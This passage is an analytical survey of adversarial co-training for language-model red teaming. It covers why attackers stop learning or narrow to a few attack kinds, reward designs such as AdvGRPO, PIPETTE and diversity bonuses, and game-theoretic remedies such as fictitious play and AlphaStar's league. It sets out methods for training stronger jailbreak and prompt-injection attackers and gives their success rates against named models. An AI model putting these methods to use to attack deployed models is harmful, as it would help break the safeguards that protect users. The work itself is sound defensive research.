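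Adjusting how fast each side learns can also keep the discriminator from getting so far ahead. Becker, Pandit and colleagues (2023), in *Local Convergence of Gradient Descent-Ascent for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, analysed a simplified GAN in which the generator moves a few points towards the real ones. With small steps, the speed of convergence in one regime is the smaller of two terms, one proportional to the discriminator's learning rate and the other to the generator's. Raising one rate therefore helps only until the other limits the speed. The analysis holds only close to the solution, so it doesn't show what ratio of learning rates would help a generator that is already far behind.

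### Rewarding an opponent for losing sometimes

The same failure occurs in simulated evolution, which doesn't use gradients. In *Rules of Engagement*, Cartlidge (2004) studied it using the numbers game, which Richard Watson and Jordan Pollack introduced in 2001 to reproduce the failures of coevolution in a very simple setting. Each player is a string of 100 bits, and the player with more ones wins. The aim is to evolve strings of all ones, but selection is based only on which strings beat which. If every string in one population has more ones than every string in the other, all the strings in the first get a perfect score and all those in the second get zero. Selection then can't favor any string over others in its population, so random mutation determines how the strings change.

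Cartlidge evolved two populations of 25 strings, called hosts and parasites, which started as all zeros. Each string played five random opponents, and higher scorers were more likely to reproduce. The parasites had an advantage because their mutations produced a one 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the hosts. In a typical run, both populations improved at first, but then the parasites pulled ahead and the two disengaged for about 250 generations. Both drifted back to what mutation alone would produce, about 75 ones for the parasites and 50 for the hosts.

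Cartlidge's remedy, reduced virulence, takes its name from diseases that spread further by keeping their hosts alive. Let *x* be a parasite's score divided by the best parasite's score in that generation. Its fitness is

*f* = 2*x*/*λ* − *x*²/*λ*²,

which is highest when *x* = *λ*. With *λ* = 1, winning more is always better. With *λ* = 0.75, a parasite that wins all five contests has a fitness of 0.89, while one that wins four of them has 0.996. Parasites that sometimes lose therefore leave more offspring, and their losses reveal which hosts are better than others.

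With *λ* = 0.75, the populations stayed engaged throughout the run. When Cartlidge raised the parasites' mutation bias to 90 per cent, ordinary parasites outpaced the hosts within 50 generations and the populations never re-engaged. Moderated parasites again kept the populations engaged.

The formula prevents disengagement but doesn't reverse it. Once every parasite wins every contest, *x* is 1 for all of them, so they all have the same fitness whatever the value of *λ*. When Cartlidge started runs with the populations already disengaged, *λ* didn't affect how long they took to re-engage.

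Moderation also produces weaker populations. To measure this effect, Cartlidge had a single population play against itself, which kept it engaged. After 600 generations, the average string had 99.1 ones with *λ* = 1, 94.8 with *λ* = 0.75 and only 75.1 with *λ* = 0.5. The best setting is therefore the highest one that keeps the populations engaged, and this can change during a run. *Autonomous Virulence Adaptation Improves Coevolutionary Optimization* (2011) describes a method that adjusts the setting continuously and reports that this was more efficient than a fixed setting on sorting and maze problems.

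Hosts that faced new random strings in every generation, instead of evolving parasites, had around 60 ones. This was well below the count for engaged hosts but above the 50 for disengaged hosts. By analogy, random attacks could train a defender better than an attacker that no longer affects it.

Keeping the population varied is not enough to prevent disengagement. Cartlidge and Bullock, in *Caring versus Sharing* (2003), compared reduced virulence with a standard method of preserving variety and concluded that reduced virulence preserves differences in scores, while the standard method preserves differences between the strings. If sixteen very different attacks all fail equally, the attacker still can't learn which is best.

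### When every attack fails

In GRPO, one can calculate how often this happens. The attacker writes a group of attacks for the same prompt, and training reinforces each one according to its advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

If all 16 attacks in a group fail and receive a reward of 0, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations set the advantage to zero by rule.) If each attack succeeds independently with probability *p*, the share of groups with no successes is (1 − *p*)¹⁶.

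| Chance of success per attack | Groups of 16 in which all attacks fail | Group size needed to keep that share at 19 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 19 per cent | 16 |
| 1 per cent | 85 per cent | 168 |
| 0.5 per cent | 92 per cent | 336 |

So an attacker learns least when the defender is strongest, which is also when a developer most needs a good attacker. Real runs are probably worse than the table shows, because some prompts are harder to attack than others. If attacks succeeded 10 per cent of the time on a tenth of the prompts and never on the rest, the average success rate would still be 1 per cent, but 92 per cent of the groups would contain only failures.

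If only one of 16 attacks succeeds, GRPO gives it an advantage of about 3.9 and each failure −0.26. This strongly reinforces rare successes, including attacks that the judge wrongly marked as successful. Like the −log *D* loss, GRPO amplifies a weak signal, but it can't create one when every attack fails.

An attacker without a signal may not stay where it is, either. Any penalty for moving away from a reference model can still act when the advantages are zero, pulling the attacker back towards its untrained state, much as mutation pulled Cartlidge's hosts back to 50 ones.

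### Giving the attacker a head start

*Learning to Attack and Defend*, which Microsoft researchers published in June 2026, describes AdvGRPO, a method that uses several measures to keep either side from getting too far ahead. The attacker first trains alone against a frozen defender. Co-training then alternates between ten steps for the attacker and ten for the defender. Half of the defender's training requests are harmless, and the defender earns a reward for answering them helpfully.

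A judge model scores the defender's reply on a scale instead of passing or failing it. The attack reward is *a*(*c* + *d*)/200, where *a* is how well the reply addresses the harmful request, *c* is how harmful it is and *d* is how detailed it is, each scored from 0 to 10. A reply that scores 8, 2 and 3 earns the attacker 0.2. A refusal still earns almost nothing, so the attacker also receives a second reward for keeping to the request, following its assigned strategy and being coherent. This reward can differ between attacks even when all of them fail. Attackers that reason before answering also receive a reward for focused reasoning that doesn't turn into a refusal.

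The researchers standardise each reward within its group before adding the rewards together, a technique called GDPO. If they added the raw rewards first, those that varied little would have hardly any influence. But if every attack fails and the attack rewards differ only through noise in the judge's scores, standardising amplifies that noise.

These rewards seem to let an attacker learn even when it almost never succeeds at first. An attacker based on the reasoning model Qwen3.5-9B initially succeeded on none of the requests in one test set and 0.5 per cent of those in another. After training against a frozen GPT-4.1, it succeeded on 79.1 and 71.0 per cent respectively. With pass-or-fail rewards, nearly every group would have been empty at the start. However, the result doesn't isolate the effect of the extra rewards, and the defender wasn't learning at the same time.

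To find out which parts of co-training matter, the researchers changed one part at a time and trained each version for 300 steps with three random seeds. They then tested the finished defenders on four fixed collections of harmful requests and jailbreaks. The table gives the average attack success rate and the standard deviation across seeds, in per cent.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
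|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 22.9 ± 5.8 | 1.9 ± 0.6 |
| Rewards added without GDPO | 5.9 ± 5.0 | 30.4 ± 14.9 | 27.3 ± 4.3 | 2.1 ± 1.4 |
| Turns of one step instead of ten | 6.0 ± 1.8 | 22.9 ± 6.6 | 28.2 ± 5.9 | 1.9 ± 0.5 |
| No head start for the attacker | 7.1 ± 1.5 | 32.1 ± 16.9 | 29.4 ± 6.0 | 3.1 ± 2.2 |

Removing the head start weakened the defender most on all four tests, while its general knowledge and willingness to answer harmless requests hardly changed. But the results varied widely across only three seeds. The increase on HarmBench is about two standard errors, and the larger increase on WildJailbreak is only about one. The attacker with a head start also trained more in total, so the experiment can't separate the effect of an early lead from that of extra practice. The tests measure only the defender, so they don't show directly how strong either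 attacker became.

The researchers argue that when both models start from scratch, the defender dominates because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new ones. If almost every attack fails, almost every reply earns the full safety reward, so the defender has nothing to learn about safety either. A capable attacker makes those rewards vary from the start. The wider spread on WildJailbreak would fit this account, since without a head start, more depends on whether the attacker happens to succeed early.

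They also compared two attackers, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, each co-trained with a 7-billion-parameter defender. The defender trained with the larger attacker complied with harmful requests less often on HarmBench (4.7 against 8.1 per cent) and WildJailbreak (21.2 against 31.7 per cent), but barely less often on DAN (24.0 against 25.7 per cent). They take this to suggest that a more capable attacker produces a more robust defender. However, they ran each size only once. The defender trained with the larger attacker also answered fewer harmless requests that looked harmful (88.8 against 95.6 per cent), so some of its extra safety may have been general caution.

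### What each remedy costs

Giving the attacker a head start requires a separate training stage, but it directly makes the attacker stronger. In the Microsoft experiments, it raised the 14-billion-parameter attacker's success against GPT-4.1 from 23.3 to 79.1 per cent on one test set, with a single message per attempt. Zhang and colleagues also give their attacker a head start, through supervised training. But the lead didn't last in the co-training run that the Microsoft researchers plotted. The attacker's rewards began high, fell as the defender learned and levelled off after about 500 steps. Neither model improved after that, and the attacker had settled on a narrow range of attacks.

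Partial-credit rewards can keep an attacker learning for longer, but they give the judge more work. They make the attacker stronger only if the attacks that earn partial credit are steps towards ones that succeed. Otherwise the attacker learns to score well without getting closer to a successful attack. The Microsoft researchers found that attackers in longer conversations often began answering the harmful request themselves instead of getting the defender to answer it, and they had to set the prompt reward to zero when this happened.

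Making more attempts per prompt avoids this problem because the attacker still earns its reward only for real successes. The computation required rises about tenfold when the success rate falls from 10 to 1 per cent (see the group sizes in the GRPO table). The extra attempts can make the attacker stronger by finding rare weaknesses it can learn from, but they don't help if it has no chance of success.

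Giving the attacker more updates than the defender brings it closer to a best response, but this works best before the defender has pulled ahead. At a success rate of 1 per cent, ten attacker updates contain about as many groups with a successful attack as two updates did at 10 per cent. Slowing the defender down keeps more attacks succeeding, but it also delays the hardening that the developer wants. If the attacker gets too far ahead, the defender has the same shortage of successes, because all its replies to an attack may fail. The Microsoft ablation doesn't test unequal update rates, since it shortened both models' turns equally.

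Deliberately weakening an opponent is harder to justify in red teaming than in Cartlidge's game. Cartlidge held back the parasites, whose job was to test the hosts. In red teaming, the defender is often the side that pulls ahead, and rewarding it for occasionally failing would damage the model the developer wants to release. A developer could instead weaken a separate copy and use it only for the attacker's practice. The attacker would keep learning, but success against the copy wouldn't show that an attack works on the real defender. When the Microsoft researchers trained attackers alone, they found that training against a relatively strong defender produced attacks that were more effective and worked better on other models. A weakened copy is therefore useful mainly when the attacker would otherwise almost never succeed. A developer can check for this during training by recording the share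 of groups that contain only failures against the full-strength defender, and can switch the attacker back once that share falls.

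## Why does an attacker narrow to a few kinds of attack?

An attacker that succeeds regularly keeps learning, but its attacks may not stay varied. If it always wins in the same way, it is a poor test, because the defender never faces other kinds of attack. Researchers call this narrowing "mode collapse", a term from work on GANs, where a mode is one of the separate clusters in the real data.

### Eight clusters in a circle

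A common test for GANs uses real data that form eight small clusters arranged in a circle. A generator that has learned the data spreads its outputs over all eight. But if the discriminator is held fixed, the generator scores best by putting every output where the discriminator's score is highest, which may be inside a single cluster. The discriminator then learns that points in this cluster are mostly fake and lowers their scores. The generator moves its outputs to another cluster, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely.

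It is less obvious why the outputs move together instead of scattering. Durr, Mroueh and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Dynamics of Generative Adversarial Networks*, studied this by replacing the generator with a cloud of *N* points. Each point moves at a speed proportional to

((*g*₁ − *g*₂)/*N*) × (slope of the score at that point) + *g*₂ × (average slope over all the points).

Here *g*₁ sets how strongly a point responds to the score at its own position, and *g*₂ sets how strongly it responds to the score at the other points' positions. In a real network *g*₂ is usually not zero, because all the outputs come from the same weights, so a change that moves one output moves others too. When Durr and colleagues set *g*₂ to zero, the cloud quickly split and covered all eight clusters. When they set it to a fifth of *g*₁, the cloud stayed in one piece and moved from cluster to cluster without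 ever settling. At that setting, with their 2,000 points, the average slope counts 500 times as much as a point's own slope.

Such a cloud can split only if the average slope across it is close to zero. This happens when the discriminator's lowest score is at the centre of the cloud, which pushes points on opposite sides in opposite directions. If the lowest score is off to one side, most points are pushed the same way and the rest go with them. Training the discriminator for more steps per generator step prevented the collapse by placing the lowest score closer to the centre. A penalty on steep slopes also prevented it, though with a weak penalty the cloud kept moving from one cluster to another, and a very strong one slowed convergence. The model assumes an extremely wide generator and a fixed set of noise inputs, so it shows how collapse can happen but not how often.

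In red teaming, the attacker corresponds to the generator, so the equivalent of extra discriminator steps would be extra training for the defender. That conflicts with the advice to give the attacker more updates so that it stays close to a best response. Giving the attacker more updates may therefore keep it strong but also narrow it to fewer kinds of attack.

### A reward for success alone

A language-model attacker has no slope to follow, but rewarding it for success has a similar effect. Suppose the attacker uses attacks of kind *k* with probability *q*ₖ, and they succeed with probability *p*ₖ. Its average reward is the sum of *q*ₖ*p*ₖ over all kinds. This reward is highest when the attacker always uses the kind with the highest *p*ₖ, even if another kind works almost as often. If two kinds work equally often, they earn the same average reward, so nothing brings back a kind that has become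 rare by chance.

The usual penalty for moving away from a reference model gives little protection. If the reference model uses kind *k* with probability *r*ₖ and the penalty has weight *β*, the best mix in the idealised case is

*q*ₖ proportional to *r*ₖ × *e*^(*p*ₖ/*β*).

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, used a penalty weight of 0.005. If one kind of attack succeeds 60 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent, the best mix at that weight favours the first by an extra factor of *e*²⁰, or about 485 million. Limiting that factor to 2 would require a penalty nearly thirty times stronger, which would also make it harder for the attacker to learn better attacks. Real training stops long before it reaches the best mix, so the formula gives the direction of the change but not its size.

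If the defender learns to resist the kind of attack used most, *p*ₖ falls and the attacker switches to another kind, as the generator moves to another cluster. If the defender learns too slowly, the attacker gains nothing by switching.

### Two experiments at Microsoft

Tava, a researcher at Microsoft, published two studies of this narrowing in November 2026. In both, the attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the defender was the much smaller Phi-4-mini. For each of its updates, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. A classifier judged which attacks worked, and GRPO rewarded the attacker only for those. The defender trained after every second attacker update.

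To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 other requests after every update. A sentence encoder turned each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Let *d*(*b*, *u*) be the average distance between the embeddings of the attacks on request *b* after *u* updates. Attack diversity retention is then

retention(*u*) = (sum of *d*(*b*, *u*) over all requests) / (sum of *d*(*b*, 0) over all requests).

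A retention of 1 means the attacks on each request are as spread out as the untrained attacker's, and 0.75 means they have lost a quarter of that spread.

Three co-trained runs ended at 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 after 24 attacker updates. Over the same updates, the share of requests on which the attacker's first attempt broke the untrained defender rose from at most 4 per cent to 85, 58 and 77 per cent. The first run had earlier reached 92 per cent. By the end, at least one attempt in eight worked on every request, so the narrowing did not show in the success rates.

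In two of the runs, retention rose to 1.41 and 1.66 before falling, so a developer who checked only after the first few updates would have concluded that training made the attacker more varied. Tava decided when to stop after seeing intermediate results, which can make the final figures look more certain than they are.

The second study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, looked for the cause by comparing ordinary co-training with a run in which the defender never learned and a run in which the attacker learned at half the usual rate. The table gives retention and the percentage of all test attacks that broke the untrained defender.

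| | Co-trained | Frozen defender | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention after 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Successful attacks after 12 updates | 50 | 61 | 16 |
| Retention after 24 updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Successful attacks after 24 updates | 84 | 67 | 53 |

Tava considered six possible causes. The first was that a learning defender blocks one kind of attack after another until few still work. But the attacker also narrowed when the defender was frozen, and it did so sooner. Its retention fell below 0.75 after 10 updates, compared with 16 in the co-trained run. Narrowing therefore doesn't require a learning defender. A learning defender may even delay it, which would fit the varied attacks that *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* reports. But the evidence for a delay is weak, because retention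 in the two runs already differed by 0.16 after two updates, before the co-trained defender had learned anything, and was nearly equal by the end. Each defender update also lasted only about 12 optimisation steps, so a defender that learned faster might have had a different effect.

Another possible cause is that some attacks work better than others, and the evidence for this is consistent. Tava compared each new attack with the most similar attack on the same request from the previous round. In all three runs, the new attack was 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed during the first 12 updates if the earlier one had succeeded. Attacks with the most common four-word opening were also 5 to 16 points more likely to succeed. By the last four updates, 83 to 88 per cent of the co-trained attacker's training attacks began with the same four words.

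The attacks it gave up still often worked. In the last six updates of the co-trained run, attacks with the common opening succeeded 62 per cent of the time and all others 52 per cent. Under the formula above, a modest difference like this is enough to eliminate the alternatives. Tava could not determine what causes the difference. The common attacks may exploit a real weakness in the defender, or the judge may be more likely to count the replies to them as harmful.

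The reward could then amplify that advantage. In all 72 attacker updates of the first study, the successful attacks were less spread out than the full set. A random sample would have been about as spread out as the full set, so from the first update the reward favoured a narrower group of attacks than the attacker was producing. But nobody measured whether the updates made those attacks more likely. In the same study, a family of attacks that was over-represented among the successes was hardly more likely than others to grow in the next round. The reward is the main suspected cause, and a run that changed only the reward would test this.

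The random selection of attacks for each update did not cause the narrowing. Each update used at most 512 attacks from a pool of well over a thousand, and the selected attacks were as varied as the rest. The main cause also can't be a few very large updates pushing the attacker into a narrow region, because the run with half the learning rate had only small updates and still lost about 30 per cent of its spread. Large updates could still have made the narrowing start sooner, since the largest early ones occurred in the run with the frozen defender.

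Much of the slower run's higher retention may be due to its attacker having learned less, so the result doesn't show that a low learning rate protects variety. At checkpoints where 40 to 60 per cent of attacks succeeded, the slower run's retention was lower than the co-trained attacker's, averaging 0.71 to 0.75 compared with 0.87 to 0.93. Each average comes from at most four checkpoints.

The last possible explanation is that the measure exaggerates the narrowing, because the attacks grew longer during training and longer texts tend to have embeddings that are closer together. Comparing only attacks of similar length raised the final retentions to 0.68, 0.57 and 0.84, so length accounts for part of the fall in retention, and for about half of it in the slower run.

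The differences between the three arrangements are tentative. Each arrangement was run only once, with one judge, one encoder and two fairly small models, and every attack was a single message. The only comparison Tava planned in advance was the one at 12 updates. The narrowing is better supported, because it appeared in all six runs across the two studies.

### Does a narrow attacker train a weaker defender?

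Narrowing would matter less if a defender that learned to resist one kind of attack also resisted the others. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this indirectly by checking whether an attacker that succeeds more often also produces a better defender. They used two existing prompt-injection attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, both trained with GRPO. Each attacked a frozen copy of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 pairs, each made up of a user's task and an injected task. The researchers saved every successful injection and used reinforcement learning to train a separate defender on each attacker's collection.

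They then tested both defenders on 40 task pairs from another benchmark, using three attacks not used in training. One was a fixed set of injections, and the other two revised their injections over up to about 250 attempts.

| Qwen3-4B, per cent unless stated | RL-Hammer | PISmith |
|---|---|---|
| Training task pairs broken at least once | 33.39 | 68.75 |
| Successful injections collected (number) | 4,282 | 7,132 |
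| Success of the strongest unseen attack on the trained defender | 27.5 | 47.5 |
| Ordinary tasks the trained defender completed | 54.64 | 60.82 |

PISmith broke twice as many task pairs as RL-Hammer and supplied more training data, yet the defender trained on its injections was easier to break. He et al. attribute this partly to PISmith reusing a few strategies on more tasks. That is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it. On 40 test pairs, 19 attacks succeeded against the PISmith-trained defender and 11 against the RL-Hammer-trained one, a gap of about two standard errors. The RL-Hammer-trained defender also completed fewer ordinary tasks, so it may have resisted some attacks because it was more cautious in general.

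He and colleagues made the same comparison in three other settings, using a Llama model, supervised training instead of reinforcement learning, or both. The gaps were only one or two successes out of 40, and one of them favoured PISmith. The results show that an attacker's success in training is a poor guide to how good a defender it will produce, but they are weaker evidence that narrowing is the reason.

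*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group that introduced a method called RETA, added RL-Hammer's injections to a defender's training data. Most of these injections followed two templates. The defender improved on average, with the success rate of unseen fixed attacks falling from 33.3 to 19.6 per cent, but this average hid a rise from 25.7 to 30.7 per cent for one of the unseen families.

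The AdvGRPO experiments in *Learning to Attack and Defend* show a similar pattern. Co-training with the larger attacker cut the success rate of HarmBench's direct harmful requests by three quarters, but it cut the success rate of DAN, a collection of jailbreaks written by people, by less than two fifths. The researchers suggest that the attacker's narrow range explains the difference, but they did not test this by training a defender against a more varied attacker.

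### Rewarding variety in the words

If rewarding an attacker for success makes it narrow, the natural remedy is to reward variety as well. But it is hard to decide what should count as variety.

The simplest methods reward the attacker for keeping its token entropy high, which means spreading its probability over many possible next tokens (the words and parts of words that a model writes one at a time). *Learning to Attack and Defend* reports on two such methods. An entropy bonus that adjusted itself during training increased variety slightly but was hard to tune. The other method kept token entropy stable, but the attacker's dominant strategy did not change.

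An entropy bonus may not stop an attacker from narrowing, because wording can contribute far more entropy than the choice of strategy. Suppose an attacker picks one of eight strategies at random and then writes 300 tokens, each with one bit of randomness. The strategy adds 3 bits and the wording adds 300. If the attacker dropped seven of the eight strategies, it would lose only roughly 1 per cent of its total entropy, and could make that up with slightly more varied wording. PISmith has an entropy bonus too, but the bonus shrinks once the average reward passes a threshold, so it is weakest when the attacker has found something that works and has most to gain from repeating it.

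Other methods compare whole attacks. RL-Hammer's developers tried rewarding the attacker when an attack shared few word sequences with its other attacks, or had an embedding far from theirs. According to He and colleagues, the attacker could earn these rewards by changing capital letters, rewording sentences or adding irrelevant text at the start, while using the same strategy as before. An attacker can similarly learn to satisfy a faulty judge.

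A reward based on wording or embeddings can still help as long as finding a new strategy is easier for the attacker than disguising an old one, though long training gives it more time to discover disguises. *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) added a reward for novelty. Beutel and colleagues (2024) rewarded attacks for differing from earlier ones, and *Learning to Attack and Defend* describes the resulting attacks as effective and diverse.

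### Rewarding new strategies

PIPETTE and RETA try to reward the strategy behind an attack instead. In *PIPETTE*, a language model reads each successful injection and explains in general terms how it diverts the agent, for example by pretending that the user's task is already finished. The method turns these explanations into embeddings and looks for a small set of shared components, called a dictionary, from which it can approximately rebuild all of them. If the columns of *X* are the explanations, the columns of *D* the components and *C* the amounts of each component used, the method minimises

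½‖*X* − *DC*‖² + *α*‖*C*‖₁.

The first term measures the error in rebuilding the explanations. The second adds up the sizes of the amounts in *C*, which encourages each explanation to use only a few components. An attack that combines two known strategies can then be recognised as a combination, so it doesn't count as new.

When the attacker writes another injection, the method finds the components that best match its explanation. A language model then grades how fully they account for the way the injection works. Scaled to run from 0 to 1, this grade is the explainability score *E*, and the attacker's extra reward is

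(1 if the attack succeeds, otherwise 0) × (1 − *E*).

The attacker gets no extra reward for a successful attack that the dictionary fully explains, and no reward at all for a failed attack, however strange it is. RETA, by contrast, also gives its variety reward for failed attacks, which could encourage odd but useless ones. The dictionary is rebuilt at intervals but keeps the strategies it has already recorded, so the attacker can't get the extra reward again by returning to an old strategy.

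To check whether PIPETTE's attacker found strategies that matter elsewhere, He and colleagues measured how well each attacker's dictionary explained the fixed set of unseen injections. On Qwen3-4B, the score levelled off at about 0.20 for RL-Hammer, stalled or declined for PISmith, and reached about 0.60 for PIPETTE. Defenders trained on PIPETTE's attacks were also the hardest to break in all four settings. On Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning, the strongest unseen attack succeeded against PIPETTE's defender in 20.0 per cent of cases, compared with 27.5 per cent for RL-Hammer's. With supervised training, the rates were 2.5 per cent for PIPETTE's defender and 12.5 per cent for PISmith's, the better of the other two.

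PIPETTE's attacker also collected the most injections, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B. Quantity alone probably doesn't explain the result, because PISmith's large collection did so badly in the same setting. But these differences amount to three or four successes out of 40, and the methods differ in other ways. He and colleagues also did not compare the model's grades with human judgements.

In the RETA paper, He and colleagues tested the variety reward more directly by running RL-Hammer with and without it. They divided each run into five phases and trained a new defender on the attacks from each phase. Without the reward, an unseen attack's success rate against these defenders rose from 20 per cent in the first phase to 25 per cent in the last. With the reward, it fell from 50 to 20 per cent. That fall looks impressive mainly because the first defender was so weak. The final rates were five points apart,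 and the run without the reward had already reached 20 per cent in its first phase.

All these attackers faced a frozen model. In co-training, an old strategy may start working again after the defender changes. If a dictionary had already recorded that strategy, the attacker would get no extra reward for rediscovering it, only the ordinary reward for success. The AdvGRPO researchers propose a strategy reward for co-training but have not tried one. They also suggest giving the attacker several different sets of instructions, or training it against a varied group of defenders, as Wallace and colleagues do with GPT-Red.

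### Keeping the best attack of each kind

An older approach keeps different kinds of attack from competing with each other. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) applied quality-diversity search, a technique from evolutionary computing, to language models. It keeps a grid in which each cell represents a combination of features, such as a type of harm and a style of attack. A language model rewrites existing attacks to fit other cells, and a new attack replaces the old one in its cell only if it works better. An attack that succeeds 50 per cent of the time therefore stays in the grid even if an attack in another cell succeeds 60 per cent of the time, whereas an attacker rewarded only for success would tend to abandon the weaker one.

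This protection is limited because the developer must choose the categories in advance, and the search has no cell for a kind of attack that nobody thought of. PIPETTE's dictionary can be seen as an attempt to learn the categories during training.

Quality-diversity search is still used to test finished models. One of the revising attacks in the PIPETTE experiments was a genetic search that maintains such a grid over 31 generations of eight candidates. It broke the open model GPT-OSS-20B on 92.5 per cent of the task pairs, while a tree search that discards low-scoring attempts early broke it on 50 per cent. The two searches differ in more than the grid, so variety may not explain the whole gap. The genetic search makes up to 248 attempts on each task pair, which He and colleagues consider too many for producing thousands of training attacks. A trained attacker reuses what it learns across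 many tasks, but because it uses the same weights for all of them, one successful strategy can take over on every task.

### Does embedding distance measure variety of strategy?

Attack diversity retention, which is measured from embeddings, only loosely reflects the mix of strategies an attacker uses. Tava sorted the successful training attacks into seven families, such as role play and hypothetical framing. At the last update, the first and third runs had almost the same retention, 0.64 and 0.62. Yet hypothetical framing accounted for 79 per cent of successful attacks in the first run and only 32 per cent in the third, where three other families accounted for between 17 and 30 per cent each.

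In one run, the mix of attack families became more balanced as the embeddings drew closer together. The attacker may have been settling on one template within each family, which would be a real loss of variety, or its attacks may only have become more alike in length and style. We can't use the family labels to tell which happened, because the encoder that produced the embeddings also assigned the labels, by matching each attack to the nearest of seven short descriptions.

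Embedding distance can overstate or understate how much two attacks differ. As He and colleagues point out, two injections with similar embeddings can divert an agent in different ways, and two with distant embeddings can use the same strategy. Names, addresses and other task details strongly affect the embedding of a whole text. Retention reduces this problem by comparing only attacks on the same request, but it would make an attacker look narrow if it used a single trick for each request, even if the trick was different every time. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, attacks on different requests also grew more alike, so the attacker did not fit this pattern.

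A more useful definition of variety would count two attacks as different if learning to resist one leaves the defender open to the other. To apply it, a developer could sort a collection of attacks into groups, train a copy of the defender on each group and test every copy against the other groups. If training on one group stopped the attacks in another, the two groups would count as one kind, however different they looked. This test needs a training run for each group, so it can't replace a measure that takes seconds to compute after every update.

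Retention is still useful as an easily measured warning, since it fell in all six of Tava's runs while the success rates rose. Steady retention is less reassuring, especially if the attacker is rewarded for embedding distance and can keep it high by rewording the same attack.

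## What do past opponents, populations and leagues add?

When the game itself causes the cycling, the remedy is to change the opponents. Besides the current opponent, each side can train against saved earlier versions of it (historical opponents) or against a population whose members target different weaknesses. A population may also help with narrowing, since one attacker repeating itself matters less if others use different attacks. Most of the evidence comes from games, especially from DeepMind's StarCraft player AlphaStar.

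### Learning rock-paper-scissors

Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest circular game. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability one third. If each new player makes the best reply to the previous one, paper replaces rock, scissors replace paper and rock replaces scissors, much as the players in the disc game go round the rim. In *NeuPL*, Liu, Marris and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on the game by self-play, and it cycled through the moves indefinitely.

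In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each new player instead plays the best reply to the average of all earlier players. Suppose the first player chooses rock, and a new player with two equally good replies picks the one the previous player did not play. The sequence begins rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, scissors, rock, rock, rock. Those nine players include four rocks, two papers and three scissors, and the best reply to a random one of them wins by an average of 1/9 of a point. After 99 players the counts are 34, 32 and 33, and the best reply gains only 1/99. The average also approaches an equilibrium in any other two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies.

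The guarantee applies to the whole collection of players, but not to the newest one alone. In this sequence, the newest player always makes a single predictable move, and the moves still repeat in the same order. The guarantee therefore requires keeping all the players and picking one at random for each game.

The double oracle method, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2003, needs fewer strategies than fictitious play. It keeps a growing set of strategies, finds an equilibrium of the game restricted to that set, and adds the best reply to that equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, if the set contains only rock, the best reply is paper. With rock and paper in the set, the equilibrium is to always play paper, so the best reply is scissors. With all three, the equilibrium is the even mixture, which fictitious play only approaches. No reply gains anything against that mixture,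 so the method stops.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues published in 2017, apply this idea to games too large to compute an exact best reply. The method plays all the saved networks against one another, records the results in a table, and computes an equilibrium from it. It then uses reinforcement learning to train a new network against opponents drawn from that equilibrium, and adds the network to the set. For an attacker and a defender, the table would be the cross-play table, with a separate set of saved models on each side.

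The rock-paper-scissors example also shows why discarding old players is risky. When the set contains only rock and paper, rock looks useless because it loses to paper and beats nothing. Once scissors is added, rock is the only move that beats it. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that a player that seems dominated may belong to a cycle that is not yet complete. For the same reason, a developer should keep attacks that no longer work.

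The equilibrium weighting may not matter much in practice. In the resource-division games that Balduzzi and colleagues studied, replying to all saved players equally did about as well as replying to the equilibrium. Their own variant, which trains players to build on their strengths and ignore their weaknesses, did better than both.

### Simple memory

In *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution* (1997), Rosin and Belew added what they called a hall of fame to simulated evolution. It keeps the best individual from every generation and tests new individuals against a sample of these as well as against current opponents. With a hall of fame in the run that Miconi and Channon described, the newcomer's losses to past opponents would have counted against it, and the stronger champion might have survived.

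OpenAI Five, which learned the team game Dota 2, also kept past versions of itself as opponents. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), it played 80 per cent of its training games against its current self and 20 per cent against past versions. When it beat a past version, it became less likely to face that version again. OpenAI Five went on to defeat a professional team and 99.4 per cent of its online opponents, but those results alone don't show how much the games against past versions helped.

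### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a war game in which each player chooses one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), builds an economy and an army, and sees only part of what the opponent is doing. Many of its strategies beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind trained AlphaStar to play the game. Every network first learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games. Twelve networks then trained at the same time for 44 days in a league, which grew to include almost 900 frozen copies saved during training.

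The league had three roles.

| Role | Opponents | When the league saves a copy | Reset to the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents (3, one per race) | 35 per cent of matches against the latest main agents; 50 per cent against all saved players; 15 per cent against saved main agents they can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiters (3) | The current main agents, or saved versions of them while the current ones are too hard | On beating all three main agents in over 70 per cent of games, or after 4 billion steps | After every save |
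| League exploiters (6) | All saved players | On beating every saved player in over 70 per cent of games, or after 2 billion steps | With 25 per cent probability after a save |

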